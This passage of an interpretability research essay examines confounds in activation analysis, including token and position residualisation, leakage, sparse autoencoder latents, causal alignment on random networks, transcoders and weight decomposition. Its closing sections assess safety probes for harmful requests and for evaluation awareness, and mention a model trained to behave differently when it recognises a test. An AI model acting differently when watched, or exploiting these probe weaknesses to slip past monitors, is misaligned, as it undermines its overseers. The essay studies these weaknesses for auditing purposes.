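Making the class means equal prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the class. For example, in an untrained network without position embeddings, position affects the variance of the attention output but hardly changes its mean. Subtracting the mean at each position therefore removes almost nothing, and a nonlinear probe can still estimate position. Dividing by the standard deviation at each position would remove this particular signal.

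*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can stay informative after LEACE, if the measure is how often a member of one group scores above a member of the other. Suppose that along some direction every non-month scores 0, while months score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet a month outscores a non-month in 90% of pairs.

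Researchers can check the removal directly by training a nonlinear probe to predict the removed variable from the remaining activations, testing it on new texts, and reporting its accuracy next to the main result. If this probe can still identify tokens, a nonlinear probe trained to predict months might be using token identity too. Removing every nonlinear trace is probably infeasible. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can do so in general without damaging the data, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

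Regressing a variable out of the features can also add information about that variable. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the standard practice in medical machine learning of regressing unwanted variables out of each feature before training a model. As an extreme test, they regressed out the label that the model had to predict. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree should then have done worse, but its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features so that these held no information about the label, the score still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, which showed that the regression itself had added information about the label to the features.

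The same can happen with activations that are often exactly zero, such as ReLU outputs or sparse autoencoder latents. Suppose a latent is usually zero but averages 0.013 on "bank" and 0.020 on "river". Subtracting each token's mean turns the zeros on "bank" into −0.013 and the zeros on "river" into −0.020, so a decision tree can now identify the token from them. A linear probe is much less able to exploit this. On the ten benchmark datasets of Hamdan and colleagues, logistic regression got worse after the label had been regressed out, as it should, but the four nonlinear methods each improved on five to eight of the datasets.

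One check for leaks is to shuffle the features, rerun the whole procedure and see whether the score is still above chance. For activations, this means shuffling them among positions before subtracting the averages. The check can miss leaks. In a simulation where the feature and the target were related only through an unwanted variable, removing that variable raised the explained variance from 0.29 to 0.42, but rerunning the procedure after an ordinary shuffle gave about zero. The leak depended on how the feature was distributed at each value of the unwanted variable, and it reappeared when the shuffle was restricted to examples with the same value.

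*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* may contain a real example of leakage caused by removing variables. Its models predicted test scores slightly better after the researchers removed sex, age and education from the features. These variables correlate strongly with the scores, so removing them should have made the predictions worse. The researchers infer that the removal leaked the variables into the features.

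### Interactions that no layer learned

After subtracting token and position effects, researchers may be tempted to treat the remainder as what the network has computed. The table for "cat" and "dog" shows why this can be wrong. Write $a = 1$ for "cat" and $-1$ for "dog", and $b = -1$ for position 1 and $1$ for position 2. All four values in the table then come from

$$5 + 2b - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b).$$

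For "dog" at position 1, this gives 5 − 2 − 0 − 2 = 1. Two ReLU units that receive the sum of a token signal and a position signal are enough to produce the interaction. In a randomised network, hundreds of units receive such sums, so these interactions will appear throughout its activations. Attention adds more, because it mixes in earlier words, which a regression on token and position doesn't include.

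The remedy is to residualise a randomised network in the same way and compare the remainders. If a probe for the month "May" scores 80% on the trained network's remainders and 78% on the randomised network's, nearly all of its success could come from mixing that occurs without training, even though token and position have been removed. Adding interaction terms to the regression is less useful, because a table of every combination of token and position would be mostly empty and would still miss interactions between neighbouring words.

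### Removing what the network learned

The average activation for "Paris" at layer 10 includes anything the layers add every time they process "Paris", such as an association with France. Subtracting the average removes this information, even though the model learned it and the layers may have computed it.

Suppose a trained network has a month direction, along which an activation measures 1 when the word names a month and 0 otherwise, and that "May" names the month in 80% of its occurrences:

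| Word | Before subtraction | Token average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "October" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "teaspoon" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "May", the month | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "May", other uses | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The remainder still separates the two uses of "May", as a test of learned computation requires. But it no longer separates "October" from "teaspoon", so a researcher who looked only at the remainders would conclude that the network doesn't represent most months.

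An early version of Dooms and Wilhelm's method removed the token directions from the encoder's input. A latent for "Golden Gate Bridge" normally fires on each of the three words when the others are there. Without these directions, such latents tended not to fire directly, because detecting the bridge depends partly on recognising the word "Bridge".

Methods that use a probe to find what to remove have a related fault. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for a concept, deletes the direction it uses from the activations, and repeats until classifiers fail. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a classifier can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy, because using both gives a wider margin between the classes. If gender correlates with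 profession in the data, the gender classifier can also use profession, and deleting its direction then mixes the two and damages both. With enough rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the activations. In the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable.

LEACE makes a much smaller edit, but it also removes the part of any other property that correlates linearly with the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen second label, so it protects only the property that the researcher names in advance.

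Researchers can choose how much token information to remove. Regressing activations on the trained embeddings and subtracting the prediction leaves in the layers' nonlinear effects on each token, while subtracting each token's average activation removes them too. A structure that survives the first subtraction but not the second depends on the token alone, but not linearly on its embedding. It could be a learned association, like the one between "Paris" and France, or the effect of a random MLP on the embedding. Repeating both subtractions on a network with trained embeddings and randomised layers would help distinguish these two explanations.

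## Which tests show that a network computes or uses a structure?

Removing token identity and position from a layer's activations does not show how later layers use what remains, so the rest of the network might not use a pattern found there. Some interpretability researchers see this as a general problem with studying activations one layer at a time. Methods such as sparse autoencoders find features of the activations, which help describe how the vectors are distributed. These may not be features of the model, which are the quantities its own computations use.

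### A curve that the model ignores

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and in all of its data $y = x^2$. Its task doesn't depend on this relationship, and the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its first layer just rotates the plane by 45 degrees:

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The layer's outputs lie on a tilted parabola. A sparse autoencoder with enough latents will split this curve into short segments, with one latent for each, and these latents are easy to explain (e.g. "$x$ is about 0.4"). But the layer's four weights all have magnitude 0.71, and they would be the same if the data had formed a circle or a shapeless cloud.

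Comparison with a randomised network would catch this case, because a random matrix also preserves the curve. It helps less with by-products of learned computation. A network can compute $|x|$ with two ReLU neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The neurons output (3, 0) when $x = 3$ and (0, 3) when $x = -3$. An autoencoder trained on these outputs will learn one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, which is 3 in both cases, so the model doesn't use the sign of $x$ even though it is the most obvious structure in the activations.

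An autoencoder can also split activations into different features from the ones the model uses. Suppose a model marks words as nouns or verbs along one direction and as singular or plural along another, and later layers read each direction separately. If the autoencoder's latents matched these directions, two would have to fire for each word. With a latent for each of the four combinations, such as "plural noun", only one has to fire, so the penalty on firing favours the combinations.

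Intervening on a latent is the usual way to test whether the model uses it, but the test is lenient. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the one the model reads, pushing an activation one unit along the first moves it 0.8 units along the second, so steering will work almost as well with the wrong direction as with the right one. An intervention also needs a candidate feature, which has to come from some other method.

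Another reply is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output distribution instead of reconstructing activations, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. An autoencoder trained this way could ignore the sign of $x$ without increasing its loss. Critics of single-layer methods welcome this, but they also count it as a concession, because the training now uses information from outside the layer. The method also doesn't solve every case. Latents for "plural noun" and the other three combinations preserve the output as well as separate latents do, and they are sparser.

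The remaining reply is that a readable description is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. Critics answer that a layer's neurons also contain everything the model uses, and nobody thinks listing them explains the model. I think a readable description is useful to someone who only wants to know what information a layer contains. It doesn't show that training produced the structure, because Heap and colleagues found readable latents in randomised networks too.

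### Latents that track the text but don't affect the output

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested interventions on small transformers trained on three artificial languages with known rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. Each transformer had two blocks and produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained autoencoders on the output of the first block.

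In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands, so a network must track how many expressions are still missing. For example, after a two-operand operator followed by one digit, one expression is missing. Menon and colleagues found a latent that fires exactly when one expression is missing, which looks like part of a learned counter. They gave the network unfinished strings and fixed the latent at zero or at plus or minus its largest observed value. In the four examples they print, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network produced exactly that many at every setting.

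The result was the same with a latent for English adjectives. Fixing it at values across its whole range hardly changed the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

These latents describe the input well, but turning them up or down doesn't control the model. This doesn't show that the model has no counter, because other latents might also carry the count, or the second block might recompute it from the tokens.

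The autoencoder can also disrupt the model. When Menon and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, the average share of valid strings ranged from 0% to 99.88%, depending on the language and the autoencoder's settings. An intervention through a poor autoencoder therefore mixes the effect of changing a latent with the effect of reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this by computing the reconstruction error on the original input and adding it back, so the model gives its normal output until the researchers change a latent.

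Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's training that rewards latents with predictable effects. For a token with latents $l_1$, it finds the token in the same text with the most similar latents, $l_2$, and mixes the two in a random proportion $\lambda$. If $g$ is the rest of the network, from latents to next-token scores, the extra loss is

$$\big\| g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) - \big(\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big) \big\|^2 ,$$

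up to a constant. It is small when mixing the latents has the same effect as mixing the outputs. With this term, they found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did change the output as predicted. Turning up the adjective latent, for instance, made nouns more likely. Grammaticality fell sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted much.

The new loss is biased toward features that affect the output almost linearly. In this English grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, wherever the adjective stands, so the network can use an adjective feature without attention. What can follow a noun, however, depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The method found no latents for nouns, and none for the bracket or arithmetic languages, where the network has to keep count. A causal training objective can therefore miss features that the model uses in complicated ways.

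A successful intervention is good evidence that training shaped the later layers, since random layers would be very unlikely to make nouns follow adjectives. It is much weaker evidence about the layers before the intervention, because the embedding alone could identify adjectives.

### Causal alignment on random networks

A more ambitious test is whether a network implements a specific algorithm. For example, the sentence "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Ana". A simple algorithm for this uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person.

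To test whether the network works like the algorithm, researchers run it on this sentence and on a second one in which the first person is the giver. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable from the second run into the first. If the network works like the algorithm, it should now continue with "Ben". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

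The variable may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers have to find it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that trains an invertible map $\phi$, called an alignment map, to separate the variable from everything else. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations from the two runs, the swap is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_B)_{\text{variable}},\ \phi(h_A)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

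Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, the method can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. These are mainly that different inputs have different activations at every layer and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. The spliced coordinates identify both sentences, so $\phi^{-1}$ can return whichever activation makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

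They showed that real maps can do something similar, using nonlinear maps built from a small invertible network on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the two-name task, accuracy at the middle layer was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learn this task in training, but the method could also align the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately than with their random versions. In a simpler task, where a small network checks whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most powerful map exceeded 80% accuracy on random weights.

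The map's power also affected where the variables seemed to be. In the trained small network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first, which suggests that the variables are harder to reach in the third layer. But nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer.

When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so it had not learned a general rule for finding the giver. Testing on new names is therefore an easy safeguard. An ordinary held-out test set is not enough, because the map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

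### When a linear intervention misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that, even with a linear map, changing a direction in the activations can have exactly the intended effect on the output and still give a false picture of how the network works.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a word names a month and −1 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary text, but later layers would predict a number if it were 1. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a month, at (1, 0), into another word, at (−1, 0). That adds (1, 1) to the activation and gives (0, 1), so the model predicts a number. The prediction changes only because the intervention sets the second coordinate to 1, which never happens in ordinary text, but the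 researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent months.

One check is to intervene on each coordinate separately. In the example, copying only the first coordinate changes nothing. Copying only the second also changes nothing, because it is 0 in both words. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, it is harder to know how to split the direction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes predictive methods such as probes, where many explanations fit the same data, from causal methods, where several mechanisms may each be sufficient for the same behaviour. This redundancy can hide the effect of a deletion, and it could also lead a researcher to find two different circuits for the same task, each sufficient but incomplete. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, some of them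 for random networks. It recommends more targeted interventions, because restricting the form of the explanation doesn't remove the redundancy.

Claims about circuits also need a fair comparison set. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts identified as responsible for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds circuits from the 425,984 latents of 26 autoencoders, one per layer of a Gemma model. On any one example, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these latents respond to the difference between the original input and an altered one. A random comparison set drawn from all the latents would consist mostly of latents with no role in the example, and almost any circuit would look important beside it. The paper instead draws its comparison set from latents that received a score on at least one training example.

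### Sparse connections between latents

Other methods use the layer's own function to choose the latents. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one autoencoder on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, and penalize connections between their latents. A person can follow the computation if an output latent for dates depends only on the input latents for "month name" and "number", but this is much harder if it depends a little on every active input latent.

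They measure the connections with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial s_{y,i}/\partial s_{x,j}$, where $s_{x,j}$ is the strength of input latent $j$ and $s_{y,i}$ that of output latent $i$. The training loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right| .$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction, and the last penalises connections. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full table has about a billion entries per token. But only $k = 32$ latents are active on each side, so at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries can be nonzero. On Pythia-410m, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser with only a small loss in reconstruction quality.

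Farnik and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a transformer with re-initialised weights. Explanation scores hardly differ between trained and random networks, but the trained network's Jacobian was clearly sparser than the random network's, even with ordinary autoencoders. The gap was larger with the new penalty. Farnik and colleagues conclude that models acquire sparse computation in training, though they call the finding preliminary.

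Derivatives describe only small changes, so the researchers also checked larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an input latent (the median strength is 2.5) and compared the change in an output latent with the change the derivative predicts. The two matched almost exactly in 97.7% of 10 million pairs, so the computation is close to linear in these latents.

I find this comparison more informative than explanation scores because it measures the layer's function. However, the main comparison counts derivatives above fixed cut-offs, so part of the gap between the trained and random networks could come from a difference in the overall size of their derivatives. Sparse connections alone don't prove learning, because the layer that rotates the parabola would have them too, since each segment of the input curve maps mostly to one segment of the output curve. The evidence comes from the gap between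 the trained and random networks. So far, the method covers one MLP at a time, in an older style of MLP than most current models use.

### Replacing the layer with a readable one

A transcoder is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than the MLP it imitates. It is trained to produce the MLP's output from the same input while keeping few of its hidden units, which serve as latents, active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

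This partly solves the problem with the sign of $x$. A transcoder for the network that computes $|x|$ would need one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, but both would write to the same output direction, so a researcher could see that the next layer receives only the size of $x$.

Transcoders also help separate the effect of a particular text from the fixed connections between layers. If latent $i$ in an earlier layer writes along direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along direction $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

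$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires. The second factor is the same for every text. The same method can show which tokens a latent responds to, by multiplying $e_j$ by the embedding table. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest scores went to pieces of surnames such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the researchers could see this without running any text through the model.

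In a blind comparison, they examined 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the inputs to the same MLP:

| | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Of these, apparently fire on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The second row is the most relevant to token identity. An autoencoder has to store the token because the token is part of the activation, whereas a transcoder has to store it only where it affects what the MLP does. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 50 latents in one layer of one model.

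A transcoder can still learn structure that comes from the text. If trained on the rotating layer, it would learn segments of the parabola and map each to its rotated copy. It would also learn something from a random MLP, because a random MLP still maps each input to a fixed output. A surname latent near the bottom of a network could come from trained embeddings alone, since a random layer would keep similar surname endings close together. To show that the MLP learned it, researchers would have to train a transcoder on a randomised MLP with the same embeddings and find no such latent.

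### Decomposing the weights

The weights of the rotating layer contain no trace of the parabola, so a method that analyses weights should be less likely to find it. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), these methods look for components that add up to the model's parameters and are as simple as possible, with only a few used for any given input.

The simplest components of a weight matrix have the form $u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. Such a component multiplies an input $x$ to give $(v \cdot x)\,u$. It reads how much of direction $v$ is present and writes that amount along $u$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output of a whole matrix at token $t$ as

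$$\hat y_t = \sum_{c} g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c ,$$

where the gate $g_{t,c}$ is zero if component $c$ doesn't matter at that token. The rotation splits into two components, which read $x - y$ and $x + y$.

The requirement that components add up to the weights is easy to meet, because singular value decomposition splits any matrix, even a random one, exactly into components of this form. Most of the constraint therefore comes from the requirement that few components matter for each input. Researchers have to choose the input text, so the result can still depend partly on their data.

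*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports the most detailed results so far. It decomposes 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. Judging by the model's dimensions, these matrices hold about 28 million parameters, and the token embeddings make up nearly all of the rest. The decomposition therefore covers what the layers do, but not structure stored in the embedding table, such as months arranged in a circle.

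The method also works on attention layers, which have been difficult for transcoders and autoencoders. The researchers used the components to trace how the model reached particular predictions. In their announcement, they add that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying the components that matter. Adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging deletions, so it can expose a component that seems unimportant only because the researchers deleted it in harmless combinations.

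*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weight matrices of models as large as Qwen3.5-27B into units that each have few connections. To check that the benefit comes from the sparse connections, it compares these units with those from a singular value decomposition and from a factorisation with a random factor. One version of the method recovers useful units from the weights alone, without any text. These units can't reflect a researcher's choice of text for the analysis, but they may well reflect the model's training text.

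A comparison with random weights is still needed alongside these controls. Trained weights are their random initial values plus the changes made in training, so some components could be left over from initialisation. If training creates simple mechanisms, a trained network should need fewer components per input than a randomised copy decomposed in the same way.

### Following a structure through training

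Partly trained checkpoints show when a structure appears. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to follow the alignment with the two-name algorithm in the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly as the model learns the task, and comes close to perfect only at the end |
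| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Eventually perfect |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect even before training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout |

The eight-layer map would have given the same result if the model had learned nothing. The linear map seems to measure learning, and because of it Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards thinking the variable is linearly encoded, though they can't justify this formally. But the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

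The dip at step 1,000 suggests that progress isn't always steady. The researchers think the model may be predicting mostly from overall token frequencies at that point and ignoring context. Someone who compared only steps 0 and 1,000 could conclude that training destroys the structure.

Even a curve that rises with the model's ability doesn't show which part of the network is responsible, because the embeddings and the layers train together. Randomising the layers of each checkpoint would help. This table extends the invented results for the "May" probe to more checkpoints:

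| Training completed | Checkpoint | Same checkpoint, layers randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 72% |
| 1% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 91% | 87% |

The layers' 4 points appeared somewhere between 1% and 10% of training, which the checkpoints' own scores would not reveal.

### Two models on the same text

Running two models on the same text keeps the input statistics constant, so if a structure appears in only one of them, the text alone can't explain it. For example, the last digit of a number was readable from Fu and colleagues' transformer but not from their LSTM, so the difference must come from the architecture or from how each network was trained.

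A useful test compares models that differ in the ability under study. The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters can work out who receives the gift, and the two smaller ones can't. A method that finds the algorithm in all four, as the nonlinear alignment did, isn't detecting what makes the larger models succeed. Size confounds this comparison, because larger models have wider activations, from which a probe can read more of the input. A better comparison would use two models of the same size, one of them trained on text without the relevant kind of sentence.

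When two trained models represent a feature in the same way, their agreement is evidence of shared learning only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement between their randomised copies. Researchers sometimes take such agreement as a sign that the feature is real, but two networks with the same trained embeddings and independently drawn random layers would also largely agree, because both roughly preserve which inputs are similar. Even with different random embeddings, texts that share many words would have similar activations in both networks.

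## Do safety probes and activation readers show more than the text already does?

Auditors check AI models for dangerous behaviour, and some of their tools read activations. A probe might flag harmful requests, deception, or signs that the model has recognised a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Activations could help because a model's written output may not mention these. But harmful requests share vocabulary and tests share a layout, so a probe may respond only to the prompt's wording or format, which a classifier with no access to the network could also detect.

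An activation depends only on the text and the model's weights. For a sufficiently skilled reader of the text, activations can add only what the weights supply, such as facts or tendencies the model learned in training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds this limit into its definitions. For a monitor that sees activations to outperform one that sees the transcript, the activations must hold information that the input doesn't. Real readers are less skilled, so a probe can also outperform a simple text classifier by using something the network has already computed and the classifier can't.

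### Classifiers that read only the text

For a safety probe, an input-only baseline predicts the same label as the probe, but from the text alone. A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs. An n-gram classifier also counts runs of two or three words. Naive Bayes, a standard method for both, gives a prompt the score

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w c_w \log\frac{p(w\mid\text{harmful})}{p(w\mid\text{harmless})},$$

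where $c_w$ is the number of times n-gram $w$ occurs in the prompt and $p(w\mid\cdot)$ is its relative frequency in the training prompts of each class. A score above zero means "harmful". Suppose that "bomb" is 20 times as frequent in the harmful training prompts as in the harmless ones, and "how to" is 5 times as frequent. "How to make a bomb" then gains $\ln 20 + \ln 5 \approx 4.6$. "How to make a cake" still gains 1.6, so the classifier will flag the recipe unless other words offset that.

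A separate language model that reads the prompt and gives a verdict is a much stronger baseline than an n-gram classifier. If the n-gram classifier matches the probe, vocabulary is enough to predict the label as well as the probe does. If only the language model matches it, the information is in the text but takes some understanding to extract.

An input-only baseline tests whether the auditor needs the network at all, whereas control tasks test the probe's capacity and untrained networks test the effect of training. The baseline needs the same training and test examples as the probe. Researchers should test both on matched data, which come from the same sources as the training examples, and on shifted data, which come from other sources or from rewriting prompts so that wording or layout no longer goes with the label. Matched data alone can't distinguish a probe for harm from a probe for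 phrases common in one collection of harmful prompts.

### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the last token's activation in the last layer of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On matched data the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers with one- to three-word features were 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of data, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues call these results comparable, and they are close, but a classifier with 95% accuracy makes five times as many errors as one with 99%.

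The probes failed on data that differed from their training data. Their harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two other collections. The probes correctly classified 79–95% of harmless prompts from a new source, but they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections, and in one case they caught none. Random guessing would catch half. One possible reason is that a probe trained on harmless instructions and harmful questions can succeed by distinguishing instructions from questions, without detecting harm.

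Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned much of the phrasing typical of the harmful collections. However, some of the false alarms may be due to odd wording, because the instructions asked for replacements that sounded or looked similar to the original words, which sometimes produced strange text (one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes").

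The probes also responded to vocabulary. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, they raised false alarms 40–80% of the time. Probes on the first layer were already 94–98% accurate on matched data, so later layers could add little accuracy.

Wang and colleagues ran Naive Bayes only on matched data, so their experiments don't show whether n-grams would have failed as badly as the probes on new sources. They did test a stronger text reader by asking three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models were right on 96.5–100% of prompts from each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. So the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned from their training data to use whatever the models use to do this.

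### Awareness of being tested

Probes for evaluation awareness usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by using texts with every combination of purpose and format. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests, and the chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. For tests in a casual format, she used the opening lines of MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

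She matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and chat messages, since the unmatched chat messages had a median of 113 characters against 248 for the questions. She then trained linear probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The entries below give the share of prompts that the layer-24 probe labelled as tests:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
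|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe in the top row tracked the format almost perfectly, as did the probes she tested at other layers. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formality.

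The probe in the bottom row could have learned to recognise MuTual's style, just as the first probe learned to recognise multiple-choice questions. The bottom-row probe saw other MuTual lines in training, and a MuTual line contains no sign of a test except that it comes from a benchmark. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept, but her experiment can't rule out the style explanation because the test data were matched and she ran no text-only classifier.

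Other studies used weaker baselines or different controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.816 for its probe, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random probes, and infers that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. But prompt length and the number of special characters are each a single number, and a bag of words would have been a harder test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched on task, style, length and topic, with one prompt in each pair mentioning, for example, a benchmark. This rules out layout as an explanation, but the prompts still differ in wording, which a word count can also detect.

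A probe that does no better than a text classifier may still be detecting evaluation awareness. A model usually has to recognise a test from the text, so even a perfect probe for awareness would correlate with textual cues. According to Devbunova, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could sort transcripts into tests and real use with an area under the curve of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, so the transcripts do contain such cues.

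The informative cases are those where the text looks like a test but the model doesn't treat it as one, or the reverse. Intervening on activations can also help. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and found that removing a direction from its activations suppressed that behaviour.

### "Reasoning" latents and the word "wait"

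The same problem arises when researchers look for sparse autoencoder latents that represent reasoning. Researchers usually compare worked solutions with other text and keep the latents that fire more on the solutions. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested whether those words alone were enough to activate these latents.

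For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the study took the 100 latents whose firing differed most between reasoning text and general web text. It found the tokens and short phrases that triggered each latent most strongly, then inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations, 45–90% of the latents fired more by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The low threshold raises these shares, as does scoring each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. With a threshold of 0.8, the share in the 14 main combinations was still 23–66%.

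The paper then examined 248 of the latents that did not respond. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, guessed what each one detected and wrote non-reasoning text that should trigger it. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages on which the latent fired most. A counterexample counted if non-reasoning text made the latent fire at more than half its previous maximum, or if a paraphrase reduced its firing to under 5% of that maximum. Gemini judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

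This test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a handful of counterexamples, so a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could fail. The paper also notes that reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no single one would pass.

A simplified model shows why an autoencoder might favour the cue words. Suppose that every reasoning activation has a component of size 1 along a direction for "wait". It also has a reasoning component of total size 1, spread randomly over 100 other directions because people reason in so many ways, so each of those 100 coordinates is typically about 0.1. With a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, the best code subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coordinate and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the "wait" coordinate shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the reasoning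 component keeps only about 1%, even though the dictionary has a direction for every part of it.

### Describing activations in words

Some methods use a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe activations in ordinary sentences, without labels or dictionaries. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and answers a question about it. Its answer could come from the target model's processing, but the verbaliser could also recover the input text from the activation, which researchers call text inversion, and answer from that.

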